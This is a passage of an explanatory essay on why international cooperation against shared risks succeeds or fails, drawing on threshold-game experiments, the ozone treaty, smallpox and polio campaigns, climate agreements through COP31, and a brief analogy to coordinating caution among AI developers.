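These results suggest that scientists might restore cooperation by locating the threshold more precisely. But warning signs may appear as a danger approaches, after a group has already spent time not cooperating. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, built this delay into a ten-round game with 240 people at an Australian university. Participants played in groups of six, started with $40 each, and lost 90 per cent of whatever they had left if their group missed the threshold.

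Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly received a vague warning that it was between $84 and $156, and others received a precise one that it was between $108 and $132.

| Information | Average contributed | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | $119 | 90% |
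| No warning | $101 | 42% |
| Vague warning | $109 | 38% |
| Precise warning | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the vague one did not help. The chance of survival rose from 42 to 61 per cent with the precise warning, though this could be luck because there were only ten groups of each kind. Hurlstone and his co-authors expect that a larger experiment would confirm the increase. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, or $22 per player. Most groups aimed for about $20 per player, which left an even chance of disaster.

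Groups without a warning did far better here than in the Magdeburg experiments, where they had almost no chance of escaping catastrophe. Repeated rounds may have helped, but part of the difference probably comes from the range of possible thresholds. The threshold here could be as low as $0, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk. In Magdeburg it was at least 100 chips, so the first 77 chips did not reduce the risk at all.

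The Australian game also differs from an existential threat because its players had only small sums of money at stake, so it made sense for them to accept a risk of disaster that would be unreasonable if human survival were at stake. Complete safety would have cost them all their money. A perfectly cooperative group would have maximised its joint expected earnings by contributing about $107, which left a 56 per cent chance of disaster. Unwarned groups contributed nearly as much.

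### Unequal players and larger groups

Most of these games gave every player the same amount of money. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used the €120 game with a 50 per cent risk of loss, but a computer made the first three rounds of payments. In the unequal version, the computer took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, as if those three had grown rich without paying for the damage. In some groups, players could twice announce how much they intended to pay. The table shows how many groups reached the target.

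| | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Non-binding pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made success harder, and pledges seem to have offset most of that disadvantage. But the samples are small. If pledges had no effect, a rise from two successful groups to six would happen by chance about one time in twelve.

The poor players had good reason not to contribute. A poor player who paid the same €14 as everyone else over the remaining rounds would finish with €14, the same as his expected payoff from paying nothing. Groups therefore depended on the rich to pay more, and to do so early. In the first free round, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in unequal groups that succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. Ninety per cent of the poor players agreed that the rich should contribute more, compared with 62 per cent of the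 rich.

In Barcelona, where the risk was 90 per cent, unequal groups always succeeded, but they divided the burden unfairly. Players who started with €20 gave about 71 per cent of it, while those who started with €60 gave about 47 per cent. The greater danger seems to have left the poorer players less able to refuse. Poor countries might also accept such terms, or they might resent them enough to refuse.

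Success also depends on group size. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, had groups of 3, 7 and 11 Chinese students play a similar game with a 50 per cent risk. Without communication, the success rate was a little over 50 per cent for groups of 3, above 30 per cent for groups of 7 and about 10 per cent for groups of 11. Letting players answer a few yes-or-no questions about their mood and expectations between rounds raised these rates to over 90, 60 and about 20 per cent. Volunteers from 33 countries later produced nearly the same results.

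Large groups can succeed, as the Magdeburg groups of ten nearly always did when they knew the threshold. They faced a certain loss if they failed, and they could tell one another exactly what they planned to give. In Wang's experiment, conversation kept players who weren't free riding from giving up when the group fell behind, but it did not change the behavior of the free riders themselves.

### Paying for people who come later

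In all of these games, the people who pay for safety also benefit from it, whereas most of the people who would benefit from preventing an existential catastrophe have not been born. Hauser and colleagues (2014) separated payers from beneficiaries with a game in which one group's choices about a shared resource determine what the next group receives. *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* explains that in later games on this model, the next group cannot return the favour, which removes the usual reason to cooperate with strangers.

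Hauser and colleagues let players vote on how much to take. According to the summary in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, voting reduced overuse by restraining selfish players when most of the group was generous. The same article reports that groups of three also left more for their successors when one member was asked to speak for future generations.

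In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) added a threshold that each generation's contributions had to reach to secure a benefit only later generations would enjoy. Groups seldom reached it unless members could punish one another, and punishment only partly solved the problem. Self-interest can also help. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) found that players usually left more behind when they had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it themselves.

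Voting works because the result binds the minority. A parliament can bind a country's citizens too, so the experiment gives some hope that democracies could provide for the future at home, but countries have no equivalent vote among themselves.

### From students to states

Milinski told IPS News that if students playing his game, with a clear goal and simple rules, fail half the time, real negotiations must be harder, because they are more complicated and involve larger groups. But some differences between students and states make cooperation easier for states, and the effects of a few can be estimated with the formula above.

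The experiments' small stakes are an obvious weakness, but larger stakes favour cooperation, because the uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the loss. If the loss in the 100 to 200 game had been €95 instead of €15, each expensive chip would have been worth its price to the buyer, and assurance would have been enough for cooperation. Extinction is a far greater loss than either. Barrett points out that if a catastrophe could be infinitely bad, as the economist Martin Weitzman's model allows, every country would want to do all it could to prevent it, whatever the others did. But he calls the underlying assumption strong, and cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that it would make a single human life infinitely valuable, which is not how people behave. A larger loss also helps cooperation less if it costs more to prevent, because the formula depends on the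 ratio between the loss and the cost.

Rivalry makes cooperation harder. A student who bought an expensive chip lost a euro but did not fall behind a rival. If each of these chips had cost its buyer another euro's worth of advantage over a rival, the widest threshold range that cooperation could survive would have shrunk from 15.8 chips to 7.7. The groups facing a threshold between 145 and 155, a range of 10, would then have been in a prisoner's dilemma too.

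Domestic politics is harder to quantify. The students spent their own money and bore the loss themselves, whereas a president spends taxpayers' money on a benefit that may arrive after he leaves office. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) came a little closer to real diplomacy by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, but the players still faced no lobbyists or elections.

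States have some advantages over students because they can negotiate for years, inspect one another and link one dispute to another. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend using these powers to change the payoffs, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions. They also point out that countries at the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks behaved much like their players, agreeing on a limit to warming and then pledging too little to meet it. This resemblance is some evidence that the experiment is realistic, though ordinary free riding could produce the same pattern without any threshold.

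### When the danger point is disputed

With AI, the catastrophe threshold would be a level of capability beyond which people could no longer control a system. Experts disagree about where that level is, how to measure progress towards it and whether it exists. That is more uncertainty than in the hardest of the laboratory games, where the players agreed on the range in which the threshold lay and could count the chips. A developer that makes its system more capable keeps the gain but shares the added risk with everyone else, much like a player who keeps a euro instead of buying a chip. If the experiments are a guide, companies and governments will promise less caution than they call for and exercise even less than they promise.

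The comparison between laboratory games and AI is imperfect, because a player in the laboratory could give more to make up for another who gave less. That is impossible if AI safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone is only as safe as the least careful developer makes them. If developers agreed on where the danger point lay, this would strengthen restraint, since each would know that crossing it alone was enough to cause disaster. Without that agreement, the developer with the most optimistic estimate of the danger point decides how much risk everyone runs.

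People who expect AI to cause extinction and people who expect a lesser disaster could still cooperate, because uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation in Magdeburg. But every player there stood to lose at least €10, whereas someone who thinks that advanced AI poses no serious danger has no comparable reason to hold back.

Better research on warning signs would help only if it were precise. A test that showed only that danger was getting closer would resemble the vague warning in the Australian game, and so would an accident that frightened people without showing them how much further they could safely go. Still, Hurlstone and his co-authors cite evidence that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

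Governments could also agree on a precise limit set well short of where the danger might begin. Breaking it would not automatically bring disaster, so they would need a penalty to enforce it. In the 100 to 200 game, suppose all ten players have agreed to contribute 20 chips each. The most profitable way to cheat is to give only the ten cheap chips, which saves €10 but costs the cheat €2 in expected losses and forgone returns. The net gain is €8, so a fine of just over €8 would deter everyone. The catastrophe deters hardly anyone, even though it costs each player €15. The fine works because the cheat is certain to pay it, if somebody can detect the missing chips and collect the money.

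## Why did states succeed against ozone depletion and smallpox?

Even the International Court of Justice cannot make a country that breaks a treaty defend itself or accept a punishment, as FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out. Yet every country has joined the treaty that bans the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and two Cold War rivals helped to eradicate smallpox. According to the standard economic theory of treaties, the ozone agreement should have been almost impossible.

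### A treaty with three members

In a self-enforcing agreement, no member has a reason to leave and no outsider has a reason to join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such agreements can usually achieve little. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2021), a set of lecture slides on one of Barrett's later papers, gives a simple version of the argument.

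Suppose 100 countries share the atmosphere. Cutting pollution costs a country 1 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.35. A country that cuts alone loses 0.65, so none does. If all 100 cut, each gains 100 × 0.35 − 1 = 34.

If the countries can negotiate, each first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to cut, and each outsider decides for itself. Outsiders never cut, and members cut only if 0.35 times their number exceeds 1, which takes at least three members.

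| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (nobody cuts) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 34 | (none left) |

If one member of a three-country treaty leaves, the other two stop cutting and the leaver's gain falls from 0.05 to zero, so no member leaves. If one of four leaves, the other three keep cutting and the leaver's gain rises from 0.40 to 1.05. A four-country treaty would therefore lose a member, and the stable treaty has three. Each of the three gains 0.05, compared with 34 under full cooperation. All 100 countries together gain 102 out of a possible 3,400.

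In more flexible versions, members can also vary how much they cut. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes this as an implicit carrot and stick, since members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. The stick is weak because doing less also hurts the remaining members.

Large treaties are possible in the model only when countries have little to gain from cooperating. If each country's cut were worth 0.015 to every country instead of 0.35, the stable treaty would have 67 members, but full cooperation would bring each country only 0.5.

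### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every UN member eventually ratified it. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries took part at first, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world followed by 2010.

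Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. Industrial countries at first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The parties agreed to a complete phase-out at later meetings, and they could tighten the timetable for gases already on the list without every country having to ratify again. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's success partly to this kind of flexibility, along with equity and accountability.

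Countries did not free ride largely because the treaty banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members. Without the ban, companies could have moved their factories to countries outside the treaty and exported from there. The ban also meant that countries lost trade by staying out. In the model, a country that leaves a treaty with 100 members saves 1 and gives up a benefit of 0.35, so it gains 0.65. If it also loses trade worth 0.8, leaving makes it 0.15 worse off. So once every country has joined, none gains by leaving.

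Reaching it is harder, because a trade ban hurts the smaller side more. If a country's loss is proportional to the number of countries on the other side of the ban, and a country alone outside loses 0.8, a country gains by joining only after 90 others have joined. Doubling the loss to 1.6 lowers this tipping point to 70. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a public good can at best produce a coordination game.

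The Protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. This assured each country that it would not be bound with only a few others. Because a handful of industrial economies used most of the world's CFCs, the threshold was also much easier to reach than one requiring 90 countries out of 100. The treaty came into force on schedule in January 1989.

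Poorer countries had less reason to join because they had done little of the damage and wanted refrigerators. China and India, whose growing use of CFCs could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts, stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined, and both did so within two years. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. A trade ban alone might have forced them to join, but it would have been harder to defend and would have caused more resentment. The payments continue. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reported a package of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million was new money.

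None of this would have worked as well if CFCs had been hard to replace. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several features that made the ozone problem easier than it looks, including reasonable substitutes, a danger that was simple to explain (skin cancer), and strong scientific agreement on its cause. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which the parties agreed to reduce in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. According to Carbon News, 164 parties have ratified the amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.3 to 0.5°C for the warming it will prevent by 2100.

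The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the latest complete scientific assessment, from 2022, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Scientists have published an executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

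The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the gases that deplete it stay in the atmosphere for decades. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong polar winds. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the gases had remained at the peak level they reached in about 2000.

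### Would countries have done it anyway?

A sceptic can reply that the Protocol solved an easy problem. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would bring the United States benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made its cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Those totals include benefits to people born as late as 2075 and depend on the value the agency put on a life. But even if the agency overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would have been worthwhile. The United States therefore did not face the model's prisoner's dilemma, which arises because a country recovers only 35 per cent of what it spends.

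Industry's interests also shifted. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, resisted regulation for more than a decade before backing international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell substitutes, and American producers wanted any limits they faced to apply to their foreign competitors too. Profit was probably not the only reason. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, the company promised to stop.

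Some economists went further and argued that the treaty only required what its members would have done anyway. In 1997 James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had cut their emissions by more than the Protocol then required. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (2002), Swanson and Mason compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded instead that the treaty had a real effect.

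The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Murdoch and Sandler studied the 1980s, when the rich countries that most wanted action were making their first cuts. Self-interest explains those cuts well, but it explains much less about why China and India joined after the offer of money, or why small countries joined when their own emissions made almost no difference to their exposure to ultraviolet light. The model described these countries' incentives roughly correctly, but the trade ban and the Fund changed those incentives. The Protocol therefore shows that willing countries can bring in unwilling ones, but it is weaker evidence that states can cooperate when none would gain by going first.

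### Cheating on the ozone treaty

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, and his colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production for years, so somebody was making the gas illegally. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, found factories in China that used it to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to attribute at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China.

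The Chinese government inspected foam producers, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back close to their level before the increase. Exposure was enough without trade penalties from the other parties to the treaty, perhaps because the culprits were private firms breaking Chinese law and the government had little to gain by protecting them. Detection still took about five years, and it depended on the gas escaping into the air, which factories could not prevent.

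Enforcement is weaker where measurements are sparse. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at the 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed a continuing gap between what countries declare and what scientists observe in emissions of another gas, HFC-23. They failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

The treaty also has a legal gap. It exempts ozone-depleting substances that manufacturers use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Instead, the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). The magazine's figures come from *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), which estimates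 that these emissions could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The harm from that delay is real but small compared with the damage the treaty prevented.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Its eradication posed a different strategic problem from ozone depletion, because a country that stopped vaccinating early endangered itself. The Ruhr University Bochum slides model it as a coordination game. Suppose a country's payoff is 4 if it only controls the disease, and 3 if it takes on the extra expense of eliminating it at home. If every country eliminates it, each gains another 5 because all can stop vaccinating. A country that thinks the others will succeed with probability p expects 3 + 5p from elimination, so it should try once p exceeds 20 per cent. The campaign needed confidence that other countries would succeed,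 and help for those too poor to do their part, but it didn't need a trade ban.

In 1958 the Soviet Union, through its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. It had eliminated the disease at home in the 1930s, but cases kept arriving from Asia. Progress was slow until 1966, when the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved an intensified campaign, passing its budget by only two votes. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the campaign. The Soviet Union gave more vaccine than any other country, about 1.4 billion doses over two decades. The United States provided money and epidemiologists, and ran a programme covering some 20 countries in West and Central Africa. By the early 1970s, developing countries were making most of the vaccine they used.

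The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979. Countries where the disease was still spreading paid about two-thirds of this, and foreign donors paid about $98 million. The United States no longer had smallpox but was spending around $150 million a year on vaccination and quarantine to keep it out. It could have paid the entire foreign share alone and recovered the money within a year of ending those measures. As with ozone, at least one rich country had enough at stake to act for its own benefit.

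Smallpox became easier to eradicate when health workers began to concentrate on outbreaks. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of each population, which was difficult in crowded or remote places. In Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine, so he traced each patient's contacts and vaccinated the people around them. This "ring vaccination" stopped the outbreak and became the campaign's main strategy. It worked because smallpox spread fairly slowly, gave nearly every patient a recognisable rash and had no animal host. The vaccine also worked if given within a few days of exposure. In South Asia, however, some health workers vaccinated villagers by force.

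The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the virus and died. WHO offered a reward for reporting any new case and sent international commissions to check countries' claims before it declared the world free of smallpox in 1980.

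Governments have never agreed on whether to destroy the last smallpox virus. Dozens of laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by the mid-1980s only two official stocks remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO's assembly set a 1999 date for destroying them, then postponed it, and has put off the decision ever since. Supporters of destruction say the stocks are the most likely source of another accident. The United States and Russia want to keep them for research on drugs and vaccines, in case someone else has the virus.

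It is reasonable to suspect that undeclared stocks of smallpox exist. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union produced the virus by the ton for military use after helping to eradicate the disease. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of it in a US government laboratory near Washington. In 2018 Canadian researchers published their reconstruction of horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail. Destroying the last smallpox samples would therefore no longer guarantee that the disease could not return.

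### Polio

In 1988, encouraged by the eradication of smallpox, WHO's members resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. Cases fell from an estimated 350,000 a year to a few dozen or fewer in the best years, and two of the three wild strains have disappeared. But the campaign has cost over $20 billion, many times what the smallpox campaign cost even after adjusting for inflation, and wild polio persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where cases rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024.

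Biology explains much of the difference. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices, and ring vaccination cannot keep up. Children need several doses, and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can mutate and cause outbreaks where too few people are immune. That risk also reduces the reward for success, since countries may have to continue vaccinating long after the last wild case. In the example above, if the reward from worldwide eradication falls from 5 to 1.25, the confidence a country needs rises from 20 to 80 per cent.

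The other obstacles to eradicating polio have been political. In 2003 leaders in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination over rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread from there to countries that had been free of it. In 2011 the CIA used a sham hepatitis vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, which increased distrust of vaccinators. Militants have killed many vaccinators, and the Taliban have restricted house-to-house visits in Afghanistan. Almost every government wants polio eradicated, but eradication is a weakest-link good, so a few districts that health workers cannot safely enter have been enough to prevent it.

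### What the successes had in common

The states that led ozone protection and smallpox eradication gained more than they spent, even without counting the benefit to other countries. This removes the model's main obstacle to cooperation and explains why rivalry between Washington and Moscow did not prevent either effort. Substitutes for CFCs and a simple, heat-stable smallpox vaccine also made both tasks cheap relative to the harm they prevented. Rich countries paid part of poor countries' costs. Outsiders could check results without relying on a government's word, because CFCs can be measured in the air and smallpox causes a visible rash on the face.

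Only the ozone treaty needed a trade ban, because a country outside it could otherwise have benefited from the repaired ozone layer while selling CFCs. The ban was possible because CFCs were traded products made by a small number of manufacturers. Barrett argues that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, and the ban worked by turning an enforcement problem into a coordination problem. Smallpox was a coordination problem from the start, and the biology of the virus made it easier to eradicate. The polio campaign has had almost the same supporters and far more money, but it is still trying to eradicate a virus that often spreads undetected.

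Neither success required a country to give up an advantage over its rivals. Changing the chemicals in spray cans and vaccinating people against smallpox made no country weaker. The exception was the smallpox virus's value as a weapon. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on such weapons, and the two countries that hold the remaining virus stocks still refuse to destroy them.

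## Why has cooperation on climate change and pandemics gone worse?

The United States stood to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer that acting alone would have made sense. But when a country acts on climate change, most of the benefit goes to other countries. *Country-level social cost of carbon* (Ricke, Drouet and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does about $417 of damage worldwide. India bears the most, at $86, and the United States bears $48, so Americans get about 12 per cent of the benefit of their own cuts. The estimates are very uncertain, and they show some cold countries, including Russia and Canada, gaining from warming.

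### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, bound industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, which had done less of the damage, had no limits. That exemption helped keep the United States out of the Protocol. Five months before its adoption, the Senate had resolved, by 95 votes to none, to oppose any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton signed the Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

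Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 per cent. But each country had to consent to its next target, so a country facing the penalty could demand an easier target or leave, as Barrett pointed out in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Canada's emissions were far above its limit when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and it incurred no penalty.

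*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol as full participants met their targets, nine of them with the help of credits bought from elsewhere. Much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, which mostly happened before any country signed. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without limits.

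In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but each country writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. Countries must report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet their pledges, and the compliance committee cannot punish them. In return, nearly every country joined, including China, India and, for a time, the United States. In Harack's terms, the Paris negotiators gave up depth to get breadth, the reverse of the trade made at Kyoto. They hoped that publicity and repeated rounds would make the pledges stronger.

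### What the pledges add up to

If every country kept its latest pledge, global emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 per cent below their 2025 level, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the UN Environment Programme's annual count. That is between a quarter and a third of the 45 per cent cut required by the lowest path still open, on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and falls back to 1.5°C by 2100. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints the UN summary, puts the 2035 shortfall at 16 billion tonnes a year for that path and 6 billion tonnes for one that keeps warming below 2°C. Total emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes.

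Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, or 2.6°C if countries fully delivered their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If countries also met their long-term net-zero promises, warming would be about 2.1°C. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the forecast was 3 to 3.5°C, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025).

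The improvement has since stopped. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and finds that collective action has stalled for five years, with some governments' retreats cancelling out others' new measures. Its estimate if governments meet their pledges is 2.6°C, the same as a year earlier, even though the latest round of pledges has closed.

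The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026 and announced that month that it would also leave the UN climate convention, on which the agreement rests. Its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Because of the American exit, UN analysts stopped counting the country's pledge, which is largely why the gap between countries' pledges and their policies seems to have narrowed, according to Mail & Guardian.

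### The conference at Antalya

The annual UN climate conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 and ended two days late without the joint political statement its Turkish and Australian presidents had proposed. The draft did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed three years earlier to move away from them. The EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) adds that opponents feared the draft's references to carbon capture would become an excuse to keep producing oil and gas.

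Participants disagree about who was to blame. Writing for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) accuse the EU of wrecking a text that many of those countries would have accepted despite its weakness on money (*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). In Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), an Indian think tank says that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions, which also failed.

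Both accounts describe the same weakness in the procedure. The conference decides by consensus, so a text needs the assent of the countries that want most and of those that want least. Agreement therefore depends on the country least willing to accept the text, even though emissions cuts depend on the combined effort of all countries. Routine business is easier to agree on. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports the presidency's count of 36 agreed items. About 80 countries also signed a voluntary target of getting 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035. But Down To Earth reports that donors offered about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with warming, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029.

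### Progress through cheaper technology

Governments have failed to meet their own target, but optimists compare today's prospects with those of 2015. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that the warming expected from current policies has fallen by about 1°C since then. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8 per cent a year afterwards, and they may be close to a peak. LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* reports that researchers at the Global Carbon Budget estimate fossil-fuel emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, though this is partly because the conflict with Iran disrupted oil supplies.

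Cheap clean energy explains much of the change. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2023* (International Renewable Energy Agency, 2024) found that electricity from new large solar plants cost 90 per cent less in 2023 than in 2010. Solar panels become about a fifth cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles. German subsidies in the 2000s and Chinese factories afterwards therefore lowered the price for countries that had contributed nothing. A country will cut emissions without a treaty once the cut costs it less than its own share of the benefit.

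This is a partial version of the escape that Rosenberg thought would need fusion power. It is only weak evidence that countries can cooperate, because China built its solar industry largely to sell panels, and nobody knows how much of the fall in projected warming would have happened without the Paris Agreement. The technology also helps less with steel, cement and aircraft than with electricity. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a transition completed 20 years late still leaves a hotter planet. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to Desdemona Despair.

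### Climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes a way to discourage free riding. Willing countries would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each would charge its own polluters, and would put the same small tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff would penalize countries for staying out, as the trade ban did in the ozone treaty.

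He tested the idea on a model of the world economy divided into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club survived. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff, because joining was too expensive. A club can therefore enforce moderate cuts more easily than the deep ones the 1.5°C goal requires. A club would also need changes to trade law, and the model left out retaliation by penalised countries.

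The EU has built something like a club. Since January 2026 its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has charged importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity for the carbon emitted in making them, minus any carbon price paid abroad. A government that taxes its own steelmakers' emissions can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. This incentive seems to have influenced Turkey, which passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, and China, which extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium, though both had domestic reasons too.

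Nordhaus had considered charging for carbon content but preferred a flat tariff, because most emissions come from power stations, buildings and vehicles, not from making traded goods. A steelmaker can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The EU's charge will not reach full strength until 2034, but it is already unpopular, and Chatterjee and Kung list it among the developing countries' complaints at Antalya. The charge shows that a large market can put a price on free riding without anyone's permission. There is no evidence yet that outsiders will respond by cutting emissions deeply, and the main reason for doubt is that the EU charges only for emissions from the goods it buys, which are a small part of those countries' total.

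### Are voters the obstacle?

In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, 89 per cent wanted their government to do more to fight global warming, although governments often say that their citizens would not accept stronger measures. The survey, reported in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, *Nature Climate Change*, 2024), covered countries that produce 96 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and another 6 per cent said they would give less. People in poorer and hotter countries were the most willing to give.

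Respondents also guessed how many of their fellow citizens would give 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points too low, and people in every country underestimated one another. The tipping point in the coordination game described earlier was one half, so someone who believed the average guess would not join in, although someone who knew the true figure would. In the survey, too, people who thought others were willing to give were more willing themselves.

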